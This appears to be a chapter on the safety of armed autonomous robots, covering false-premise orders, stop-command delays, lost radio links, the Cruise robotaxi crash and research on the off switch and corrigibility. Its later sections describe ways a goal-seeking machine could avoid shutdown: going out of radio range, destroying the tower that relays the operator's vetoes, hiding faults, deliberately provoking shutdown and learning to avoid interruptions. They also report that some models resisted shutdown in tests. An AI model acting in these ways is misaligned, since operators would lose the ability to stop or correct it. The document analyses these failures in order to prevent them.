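### Declining and asking

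Designers can also give the robot permission to decline a task. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of invented summaries of empty files fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. The option worked less well on programming problems with one incorrect test. It probably helps most when the contradiction is obvious, because an empty file is easier to detect than an incorrect test.

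A simple warning can also help. *Beyond Description* (Liu et al., 2025) asked models about physical actions, using some questions with false premises. On one set of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 517 answers that scored zero. The number fell to 151 when Liu et al. warned the model that the question might contain a false premise. They attribute the 366 corrected answers to the model's earlier willingness to accept the premise, and the remaining 151 to failures to understand the scene. By that count, about 70% of the original failures came from compliance, which better cameras would not have fixed. Attaching the same warning to every military order might make a robot doubt sound orders as well, so a test would have to count both the false premises it accepts and the sound orders it doubts.

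A robot should investigate before declining an objective. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests robots that receive directions to an object that is not there. The correct response is to gather evidence and then report that the object cannot be found. At the house, that could mean looking through a second window before reporting that the fighters have gone.

A robot that does not shoot the family may have lost sight of them rather than declined the order. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), a test for models that turn instructions and camera images into movements, addresses this by pairing each false order with a matching valid one. It diagnoses a failure on the false order only if the robot could carry out the valid one, and it also measures whether the robot kept approaching the target. Tests of armed robots should do the same, because a robot that advances on the family with its gun raised has not declined the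 order, even if it never fires.

Asking the operator is the most natural remedy, but current systems do not do it reliably. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites work showing that search agents rarely ask about ambiguous requests. It also cites studies in which agents acted on claims in files without checking them, and some models ignored the results of checks they had requested. The models in WARBENCH also rarely asked for clarification. Designers would probably have to require robots to ask the operator whenever the evidence and the order conflict.

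The answer must also be good enough to justify a shot. Suppose p is 50%, asking costs nothing, and the operator approves every real combatant but also wrongly approves a share e of civilians. Asking then has an expected value of

**pG − (1 − p)eL**

With G = 1 and L = 19, this is above zero only if e is below 1 in 19, or about 5%. An operator who approved firing on one civilian in ten would do more harm than a robot that held fire every time it was unsure. If B is greater than L, the robot has no reason to ask, because killing a civilian and completing the mission scores better than holding fire.

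The officer who believed at noon that the house was full of fighters probably still believes it, and would give the same answer if the robot only asked him or her to confirm the attack. The robot should therefore send the picture and explain that it shows five people sitting down, two of them small, with no visible weapons, rather than a house full of fighters. It should also not treat silence as an answer, because the recipient may not have heard the message. According to Cox, the Vincennes sent ten radio warnings to Flight 655, but none on the air traffic control frequencies, and the pilot was talking to controllers for much of the flight.

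### Orders that cancel themselves

An officer can write the assumptions behind an attack into the order as conditions. For example, the order could be "clear the house if at least three armed people are still inside and there is no sign of civilians, and not after 13:00" rather than just "clear the house". If a condition fails, the robot loses its permission to attack and no longer gets a reward for completing the mission. The order then also includes the duty to call off the attack.

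Requiring confirmation that no civilians are present is safer than cancelling the mission only when the robot detects one, as with the governor's rule about hospitals. An enemy who learned the conditions could keep a child near the door to stop the mission, but the child would still deserve protection.

Some conditions are easy to check. On the Vincennes, a program that compared the spoken reports with the recorded altitude could have flagged the contradiction in seconds. Crowe recommended examining whether the ship's large display could show "ascending" or "descending" beside a contact, so that officers would not have to find the number on another screen.

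No condition helps when the evidence gives no sign that a premise is false. Englert and colleagues describe a person who sees a villain pulling a railway switch to send a runaway trolley towards some workers. The only way to stop the villain is to shoot her. But rust has jammed the switch, so the workers were never in danger, and the person can't see anything that would be a reason not to shoot.

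## Stop commands, lost radio links and safe states

A person may know something that a robot's sensors have missed. Suppose an infantry robot is firing at an upstairs window, and its operator, watching by video, sees a child there. The robot's software has detected no reason to call off the attack, so the operator has to stop it.

### How long a stop takes

Stopping the robot takes six steps. The times below are illustrative, and assume that the operator is already watching and that the radio works.

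| Step | Time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices the fault | 3 s | Too many robots to watch, delayed video, too much trust in the machine |
| The operator decides to stop it | 2 s | Unclear authority, fear of leaving soldiers without cover |
| The operator sends the command | 1 s | Wrong robot selected, wrong code |
| The link carries it | 0.5 s | Jamming, hills, a severed cable |
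| The robot obeys | 0.3 s | A frozen computer |
| The gun reaches a safe state | 0.2 s | A stuck mechanism |

A machine gun that fires 600 rounds a minute would fire 70 more rounds in those seven seconds. The operator accounts for six of the seven seconds, so a faster radio would save very little time. All six steps also have to work. If each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence works about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

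A person watching several machines takes longer to notice a fault in one. Just Security quotes Anduril's description of its drones as teams "under the command of a single human operator". If an operator looks at ten robots in turn for three seconds each, a fault in one can go unseen for 27 seconds, in which time a robot firing ten rounds a second would fire 270 rounds.

An operator who trusts the robot may be slow to stop it, even when looking at the right screen. After seeing it identify a hundred people correctly, the operator may assume that it is right about the next one too, and dismiss a child on the screen as a fault in the video.

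A stop command can fail because of ordinary mistakes. If two robots' track numbers are swapped, as may have happened with two aircraft on the Vincennes's computer, the operator could stop the wrong robot. The command also needs a secret code so that the enemy cannot use it to switch the robot off. If nobody loads the code, as happened with one of the Patriot battery's identification codes, the robot cannot accept a stop command from its own side.

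If the robot's computer freezes, it cannot process a stop command, so a separate circuit should be able to cut power to the trigger. This circuit would not remove any incentive a goal-seeking machine might have to avoid being switched off. It also cannot stop a bullet that has already been fired, and a heavy robot needs time to stop moving.

### What the US directive demands

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised text of Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The Pentagon must also be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off and a display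 that shows the system's status.

The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets people end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is a demanding standard for a machine gun on a street. If two seconds of fire into the wrong window would be unacceptable, a gun that its operator needs seven seconds to stop does not meet the standard, even if the off switch works well.

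The glossary lists causes of failure that could disrupt any of the six steps. They include operator error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, coding errors, "communications degradation" and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The enemy can also cause failures through cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (sending false signals) and decoys. The glossary adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets", so the directive allows some risk of attacking the wrong person.

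That list is the only place where the 2023 text mentions degraded communications, and it doesn't specify how a weapon must respond to them. A robot that loses its radio link cannot get input from its operator, but if it is still inside its permitted hour and area, the requirement to end the engagement may not apply.

The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did have a rule for this. It required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, if communications were degraded or lost, could not select and attack any target that an authorised person had not already selected. A robot ordered to fire on one trench could therefore keep firing at it after losing contact, but could not start firing at a man in the next field.

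Dropping this rule may matter less than it seems, because a weapon that chose new targets whenever its radio failed would not fit the 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Still, engineers are more likely to build and test a lost-link mode if a rule explicitly covers lost links.

Human Rights Watch compared the two versions and welcomed the new limit on area, but criticised the removal of several references to "control". It also noted that the 2012 text called for measures to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required, while the new one calls only for "sufficient confidence". Neither version gives a number for how reliably a weapon must stop.

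In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, both of which are very hard to do from a distance without a link. It also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable a military AI system, so the designers of a stop command have to prevent both the supplier and the enemy from using it.

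A Senate committee proposed firmer rules the same month. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's draft defence bill would require methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms "to enable manual control". The draft faced an uncertain path through Congress. Manual control is a good fallback when a soldier is beside the robot, but a distant operator would need the radio link that may just have failed.

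### Losing the link

How easily an enemy can jam a robot depends partly on where its operator is. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance, so

**signal ÷ jamming = (operator's power ÷ jammer's power) × (jammer's distance ÷ operator's distance)²**

where both distances are measured from the robot. Suppose the two transmitters are equally powerful and the jammer is 1 kilometre away. An operator 5 kilometres away produces a signal 25 times weaker than the jamming. A soldier 50 metres away produces one 400 times stronger. Buildings, aerials and anti-jamming techniques change these figures a lot, but giving someone in the squad a short-range stop control is an obvious precaution. That person may also see the street better than the distant operator does.

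The robot also has to detect when the link is lost, because silence might only mean that the operator has nothing to send. A common solution is a heartbeat, a short signal that the operator's equipment sends at regular intervals. Suppose it sends one every second and 10% go missing at random. If the robot treats three misses in a row as a lost link, it will raise a false alarm about every 18 minutes. If it waits for five, it will raise one about every 31 hours, but it will spend two more seconds unsupervised each time the link really fails. Jamming and hills block many signals in a row, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice.

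Once the robot has concluded that it is alone, it needs a default. Each of the usual choices can get people killed:

| Default | Where it works | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The robot is guarding a road that civilians use | The robot is covering six soldiers as they withdraw across a field, and the enemy gunner can now shoot at them freely |
| Return | The robot is scouting alone | It drives back to the squad's hiding place with an enemy drone following it |
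| Wait where it is | It has gone behind a hill and a relay drone will soon restore the link | It stops in a narrow alley and blocks the way out for wounded soldiers |
| Continue | It is carrying a wounded soldier to an aid post | It attacks a trench whose occupants have just surrendered to another squad |

A lost radio link is hardest to handle when the robot is covering a withdrawal. If it stops firing halfway through, it enters what its designers may call a safe state but leaves the soldiers in the field without covering fire. If it keeps firing, nobody can stop it when the enemy gunner it is targeting is wounded or a medic reaches him.

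A commander could narrow the choice before the withdrawal begins. For example, the commander could let the robot keep firing at one position for 90 seconds after losing contact, using no more than 60 rounds, and then require it to hold fire. That would fit the 2012 rule, because a person has already selected the target. But the robot would still have to rely on its own cameras to detect whether the gunner is surrendering, and 90 seconds may be too short if a soldier falls and the others go back for him.

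The gun and the wheels can also have different defaults. A robot could hold fire and return, or wait for a minute and then return. But the enemy will soon learn any default after watching a few robots lose contact. If jamming makes the robots hold fire, an attacker will switch on a jammer just before an assault. Robots that continue when jammed can't be disarmed this way, but their own side can't call them back.

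In Ukraine, both sides have built drones that continue their missions when jammed, because a drone that turns back whenever it loses its signal is of little use at a front full of jammers. According to Just Security, the terminal guidance on early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US attack drone, could keep pursuing an operator-selected target after the connection failed. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their course and pick out targets after losing the signal.

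Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone in 2025 as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. This account comes from Russia's opponent in the war, though the drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia without antennas also flew with no radio link.

The difference between Spiderweb and the V2U is larger than the engineering suggests. If a drone loses its signal on the way to a parked bomber, the operator's choice of target stays valid for the rest of the flight. But a man who was holding a rifle when the signal dropped may have put it down before the attack, so the decision to target him may no longer be valid. Setting a weapon to continue its attack after losing the signal is therefore much riskier on an infantry robot than on a drone attacking aircraft.

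### A safe state that dragged a pedestrian

Driverless cars have defaults for emergencies too, and one of them badly injured a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. She was crossing a road against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from a technical inquiry by Exponent, an engineering firm:

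| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman in the next lane, in view of the taxi's camera |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane. Braking now would avoid her, but the taxi speeds up slightly |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
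| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The software responds to a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, with a tyre on her leg |

It had dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived.

Cruise meant the pull-over as a safety measure. It had programmed its cars to get out of traffic after certain collisions and reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal.

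Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found had led the car to drive on. The car failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own location wrong. Its body partly hid her from its lidar. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

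The car had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, and its stop procedure relied on the same mistaken picture of the scene to choose what was meant to be a safe response. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a self-test would probably have reported that everything was working.

The slipping wheel was more useful than the cameras because it triggered a slowdown even though the software hadn't detected that anyone was trapped. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A simple signal that doesn't depend on identifying anything can be a better trigger for stopping than a sophisticated one.

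Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before it moved again. They connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only about a twentieth of a second. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for stalling and blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to keep its cars moving. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles and told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that with its new software the car would have stayed where it was.

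Cruise commissioned the inquiry and redacted parts of it, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it shows the company in the best possible light. The admitted errors are therefore more believable, though there may have been others.

An infantry robot could repeat this accident. Suppose a blast knocks out its radio and throws a soldier to the ground behind it. The robot reverses ten metres into cover by default when it loses contact, but mud is blocking its rear camera. If its software treats the blocked view as a clear path, it will drive over the soldier.

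A damaged robot can lock its gun and stand still without knowing anything about the scene, but it needs that knowledge to move safely. A designer could require that, after a blast, the robot move only with fresh evidence that its path is clear or a go-ahead from a nearby soldier. Standing still can also hurt people, for example if the robot has come to rest on someone's leg, but it gives others a chance to lift the robot off.

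Waiting for remote staff is a weaker remedy in war than in San Francisco, where the taxi had a working connection and was not under fire. If a robot's radio is jammed and it waits for permission to move, the enemy might reach it first.

The accident also raises the question of when to stop the other machines. By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The company kept its other cars on the road, and its chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event", as Koopman recounts. Cruise halted driverless operations in California three weeks later, when the state suspended its permits. Robots that share software also share its faults, so an officer who sees one fire at a medic has a strong reason to stop every robot running that software. But stopping them all could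 disarm every squad relying on one at that moment.

### Limits that need no radio

Commanders can also set limits in advance that take effect without a command. The US directive requires weapons to stay within the intended time and area, and a limit on ammunition would work similarly. These limits cap the harm a robot can do before someone intervenes, though they don't make it better at recognising a farmer.

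An ammunition limit is the simplest to enforce because it needs only a counter on the gun. Suppose the gun locks after every 20 rounds until a person renews its permission to fire. The robot would then fire at most 20 rounds, instead of 70, during the seven seconds the operator needed to stop it, without a better radio or faster human reactions. However, the gun may also lock while it is protecting the squad.

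A time limit on the robot's permission to act requires only a reliable clock. If the permission expires after a minute, the robot stops unless somebody renews it, even when jamming would block a stop command. Ten minutes may be a reasonable limit in an abandoned quarry but far too long on a busy street.

An area limit is easier to get wrong because the robot has to know where it is. The Cruise car did not know where it was, and an enemy can transmit false GPS signals. At 1.5 metres a second, a robot with a wrong position could travel 900 metres in ten minutes. A second limit, on the distance travelled as measured by wheel rotation, would catch a large error without using GPS. Slipping in mud would make that measurement inaccurate, but probably not by hundreds of metres.

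The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, which cannot judge anything. The protocol's Technical Annex requires that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

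Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may therefore remain after a month, but only one may still be working after four. If 10% do fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail in no more than 1% of those:

**0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001**

The backup disables the mine by using up a part it needs, such as its battery. A robot's gun could work the same way, with a lock that stays open only while a small battery powers it. When the battery ran down, the gun would lock even if the robot's computer had crashed.

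Under the Protocol, soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these features only inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. In effect, such a mine must either be supervised or stop working after a set time. A robot that has lost its link is no longer supervised, which is a good argument for making it stop working after a set time too.

The standard does not protect a villager who steps on a mine on the second day, and many countries have joined a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Thirty days would also be far too long for a machine that can drive into a village. But the figures show that governments can agree on how reliably a weapon must stop working, even if it cannot identify its victims.

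Directive 3000.09 excludes mines and sets no comparable figure for the weapons it covers. An equivalent rule might require that no more than 1 robot in 1,000 can still fire a minute after its permission expires. It would be harder to decide how long the permission should last, because soldiers crossing a field may need more time than their commander expected.

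## Whether a goal-seeking machine will let itself be switched off

A timer or an ammunition lock protects people only if the robot leaves it alone. A sentry gun will leave it alone because the gun cannot plan. A robot that plans compares the likely results of many actions, some of which may affect whether anyone can stop it.

### Why a goal is enough

Suppose a robot scores 100 points for clearing a building and nothing if its operator stops it first, and it estimates a 30% chance of being stopped. On the open street, where the radio works, its expected score is 70. A detour behind some concrete garages loses it 5 points but blocks the signal, which raises the expected score to 95. A planner that picks the route with the highest expected score goes behind the garages. It would take the same detour around a patch of mud with a 30% chance of trapping it, because it is avoiding a lower score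 and has no fear of the operator or instinct to survive.

Staying switched on is useful for almost any task, so a machine can have this goal without its designers programming it in. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a shorter version of this argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

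The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that a machine pursuing one goal will usually achieve less of it if its programmers substitute another. A robot that scores points for attacks would score fewer under new rules of engagement that let it fire only when fired upon, so it would have a reason to avoid the update.

Researchers dispute how far this generalises. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published proofs that people often cite to show that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. The intuition is that staying on leaves more outcomes open. If shutdown is one of ten possible outcomes, a goal picked at random will rank one of the other nine highest 90% of the time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that facts about most possible goals are weak evidence of how a particular machine will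 behave. It also objects that avoiding shutdown is a much weaker conclusion than the catastrophe people want to infer from it.

Both objections are reasonable, but neither gives much reassurance about an infantry robot. Its goals would not be random, and nearly all of them, such as taking a house or guarding a road, require it to be running. Its resistance also would not have to cause a catastrophe to matter, since a robot with a machine gun could kill a family by missing one stop command.

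### The simulated drone that attacked its operator

The best-known example is a simulated drone test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain in 2023. According to PolitiFact's summary of his account, the drone had to find and destroy missile sites, and a human operator gave the final instruction. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so when the operator refused permission, the drone attacked the operator. After further training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

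Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The War Zone reports that he also said the air force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated". The story is therefore not evidence of what any real drone has done, though Hamilton still called the outcome plausible.

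The scenario of a drone that kills its operator to stop the vetoes is partly right as an argument. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys and the operator vetoes three attacks in ten. It averages 7 points per site with the operator and 10 without. A penalty of 1,000 points for killing the operator protects the operator, but the drone would still gain 3 points per site by destroying the tower that relays the vetoes. If the designers add a penalty for destroying the tower, the drone could fly out of radio range instead.

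Soares and colleagues expect any penalty to give the machine a reason to search for a method its designers did not list. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

People rarely notice that the story also assumes the drone may attack without hearing from its operator. Otherwise, destroying the tower wouldn't help it. If the drone needed new approval for each site, and a separate lock enforced this, it couldn't earn any points with the operator dead. It would then have a reason to keep the operator alive, though it might also have a reason to report doubtful sites as certain to get approval.

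### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a way to make a robot benefit from leaving its off switch alone. In their model, a robot with a possible action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the action is a shot that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth

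**0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2**

Switching off is worth 0. An operator who always judges rightly would allow the good shots and stop the bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. If the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the shot is good or bad, deferring is worth

**0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e**

A more confident robot gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99. Its sums are different:

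| | Unsure robot (good shot 60% likely) | Confident robot (good shot 99% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect operator | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defers to an operator who errs with probability e | 6 − 14e | 9.9 − 10.1e |
| Stops deferring when e is above | About 43% | About 2% |
| What it does then | Switches itself off | Acts without asking |

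Here, a robot "prefers" an option only in the sense that the option has the higher expected value. The unsure robot prefers to defer even to a fairly poor operator, and shuts itself down if the operator is worse than that. The confident robot prefers to bypass any operator who errs more than about one time in fifty.

The paper proves more generally that deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the human always chooses correctly, because the human then blocks only bad actions. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But if the robot is certain what the human wants, deferring is best only if the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

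That example is sensible for a toddler. The trouble is that a confident robot would apply the same reasoning to a tired sergeant.

### The same game under fire

An operator in a firefight may well be wrong more than 2% of the time, because they have only five seconds of delayed video for a decision that deserves five minutes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Combat may reverse this pattern, since the decisions that matter most are often the most rushed.

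Almost all of the confident robot's loss comes from the operator stopping good shots, which accounts for 9.9 of the 10.1 points in its formula. The other 0.2 points come from the operator allowing bad shots. An army might want an operator who stops the robot whenever there is doubt, but under this formula that caution would give the robot a reason to bypass the operator. False stop commands from the enemy would have the same effect. If they blocked more than about 2% of good shots, the robot would do better by ignoring the switch, even with a perfect operator.

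Delay also matters because deferring to a perfect operator gains the confident robot only 0.2 points. If waiting loses more than that, acting first has the higher value. The robot could still leave its switch working and let the operator interrupt it, which is roughly how an operator-supervised weapon works, but it would already be firing when the operator stepped in.

All this assumes that the robot's 99% estimate is accurate. Suppose the operator errs 10% of the time, and the true chance of a good shot is 60% because the recognition software is badly calibrated. The robot calculates that firing is worth 9.7 points and deferring 8.89, so it fires. At 60%, firing is actually worth −2 and deferring 4.6, so the robot loses 6.6 points by firing. If the 99% estimate were right, it would lose 0.81 points by deferring. On these figures, always deferring is the better policy if more than about 11%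 of the robot's 99% estimates should have been 60%.

A robot that accounted for the fault in its software would no longer be 99% confident, so its own calculation would tell it to defer. But the robot that most needs an off switch is the one that does not know its software is faulty, and it cannot make this correction.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful. An infantry robot this uncertain might ask about every door on a street.

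### Corrigibility

In the off-switch game, a machine defers to people because it calculates that it should, and it can stop deferring if the calculation gives a different result. Soares and colleagues wanted a more dependable form of corrigibility, which is a machine's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. They require a corrigible machine to tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It must also repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it builds or changes other systems.

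If shrapnel damages the receiver for a robot's stop commands, the robot should report the damage. If the robot launches a small drone to look over a wall, the drone should obey stop commands too.

Nayebi (2026) restates the requirements and describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than specifying all of human value. That is a large part of its appeal for weapons, because lawyers may disagree about how many civilian deaths would be justified in destroying a headquarters but still agree that the robot should stop when its commander orders it to.

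Soares and colleagues studied a small version of this question, called the shutdown problem. They looked for a scoring rule that makes a machine shut down when someone presses a button, gives it no reason to prevent or cause the press, ensures that any machines it builds also obey the button, and otherwise leaves it to do its job. The obvious approach is to score the mission as usual if nobody presses the button and award a fixed number of points, c, for shutting down if somebody does.

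Choosing c is the difficult part. Suppose the mission is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the off switch. By giving up 1 point, the robot can either cut that chance to 10%, perhaps by hiding a fault from the operator, or raise it to 90%.

| Points for shutting down (c) | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
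| 2 | **6.0** | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | **15.0** | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The robot gains by avoiding the press when c is 2 and by provoking one when c is 20. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise whenever such manipulation is possible and c is low or high enough. They warn that a machine with too high a c might deliberately cause harm so that people would shut it down. An armed robot could do that by firing near its own squad.

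Setting c to 10 makes shutting down worth exactly as much as the mission, so the robot leaves the button alone. This approach, called utility indifference, requires carefully keeping c equal to the mission's value. If the mission becomes urgent and its value rises to 30 while c stays at 10, leaving the button alone is worth 20 and avoiding the press is worth 27.1, so the robot avoids the press.

An indifferent robot also has no reason to maintain its off switch. If repairing the stop receiver would lower its score by a tenth of a point, it leaves the receiver broken, because it gains nothing from the repair. As of 2015, Soares and colleagues had found no proposal that met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

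They were also sceptical of relying on uncertainty, the approach that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopted a year later. They imagined a machine that must maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Being unsure about the details does not help if the designers gave the machine the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this by having the robot treat a person pressing the off switch as evidence that it is wrong, but somebody still has to program that interpretation correctly.

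### Learning without learning to avoid the switch

A robot can learn to avoid being switched off without reasoning about the switch. Suppose a robot learns patrol routes by trial and error. It scores 10 points for completing a trip down the main street and 8 for a back lane. The operator stops the robot on half its trips down the main street, and a stopped trip scores nothing. The main street then averages 5 points, so the robot learns to use the lane, where the operator may not be able to see it.

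Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed safe interruptibility in 2016 to address this problem. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives their definition, which requires the expected value of what the robot learns to be the same whether or not people interrupt it, however long training lasts, so that it learns about the streets without learning the pattern of interruptions.

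Orseau and Armstrong proved that some standard learning methods already have this property and that others need only a small change, according to a summary by MIRI (2016), the research institute where Soares worked. Two methods show the difference. Each estimates an action's value by adding the immediate reward, r, to the value of what comes next:

**Sarsa: r + γ × value of the next action the robot actually takes**

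**Q-learning: r + γ × value of the best next action it could take**

When the operator forces a stop, the next action is "stop", which is worth 0. Sarsa includes that zero in its average, so its estimate for the main street falls to 5. Q-learning uses the value of carrying on, so its estimate stays at 10 and the robot keeps using the street. A small change can fix some methods, including Sarsa.

The proof covers only what a robot learns from interruptions. It does not guarantee that the robot will obey them, and it does not cover a planner that already has a map of radio coverage and can work out where stop commands won't reach it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* extends the idea to several robots learning together, where halting one changes the situation for the others. If the lead robot often stops near a certain officer, the one behind it may learn to avoid that officer.

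Safe interruptibility also discards information that an army would want to keep. If an operator stops a robot because the main street is full of families, a robot that learns nothing from the stop will drive down the street again the next day and need stopping again. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot treats a stop as evidence that the action was bad. Designers could keep stops out of the robot's own learning but have people review the reasons for them before retraining it.

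### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later asked how much of the problem comes from the scoring rule and how much from rational choice itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) re-examines his 2024 argument. Thornley considers a machine that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. He makes six assumptions about how it chooses, including that its preferences do not depend on which options are on offer, that they are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the last decision.

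Thornley shows that, under these conditions, the machine prevents shutdown if it expects to achieve more by staying on, and causes shutdown if it expects to achieve more by being off. A robot covering a squad's withdrawal could get itself switched off while the soldiers are still in the open if it expects to lose more points for hitting civilians than it can gain by protecting the squad.

Thornley also finds a trade-off between making a robot patient and making sure it can be switched off. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each minute it runs and would lose 5 points by blocking its off switch. Blocking the switch would lower its score if it counts only the next three minutes, but raise it if it counts the next hour. Designers could therefore make a robot safer by shortening the period it counts, but a robot that counts only three minutes cannot plan a two-hour approach to a village.

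The theorems leave open which assumption to give up. Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that a machine must rank every pair of outcomes. The robot would prefer a cleared house to an uncleared one if it ran for an hour in both cases, but it would have no preference between running for ten minutes and running for an hour. It would then have no reason to give anything up for extra time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) supports incomplete preferences and also argues for "non-Archimedean" ones, in which no quantity of one good can make up for losing another. A robot with such preferences could rank obeying a stop command above any number of cleared houses.

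These results apply to idealised decision-makers. Engineers would still have to train a real robot to have the right preferences and to keep them in unfamiliar places, and the evidence on learned goals gives little reason to expect that to be easy.

### Why present robots do not do this, and when they might

Ground robots in Ukraine do not appear to plan like this. Most have a human driver, and nobody has reported that the AI KIT navigation module takes its own off switch into account. Soares and colleagues say it is easy to make simple machines shut down at the press of a button, but the problem begins when a machine can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or manipulating the people who might press it.

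This reply is correct for now, so a jammed radio is a far more urgent problem than a robot that resists shutdown. But the reply would no longer hold once a robot's choices affected its chance of being stopped and its score rewarded it for avoiding stops. Neither condition requires anything close to human intelligence. A route planner meets the first if it can take the robot out of radio range, and the second if its designers penalize unfinished missions and let it predict where operators tend to intervene. A learned controller could meet both without any model of the switch, as the patrol example shows.

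Language models could lead robots to resist shutdown sooner, because they are trained on text about off switches and can make plans that account for how people will act. Researchers have reported that some current models resist shutdown in artificial tests. A robot that used such a model to interpret orders would also write the reports that its operator relies on when deciding whether to stop it. A separate circuit could still cut power to the trigger, but the operator would need a reason to use it.

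Engineers can test for shutdown avoidance before it becomes serious. They could simulate the same mission many times, with and without an operator who sometimes intervenes, and compare the robot's routes and reports. If the robot spends more time out of radio contact in the runs with the operator, that is a problem whatever the cause.

### Microsoft's draft code

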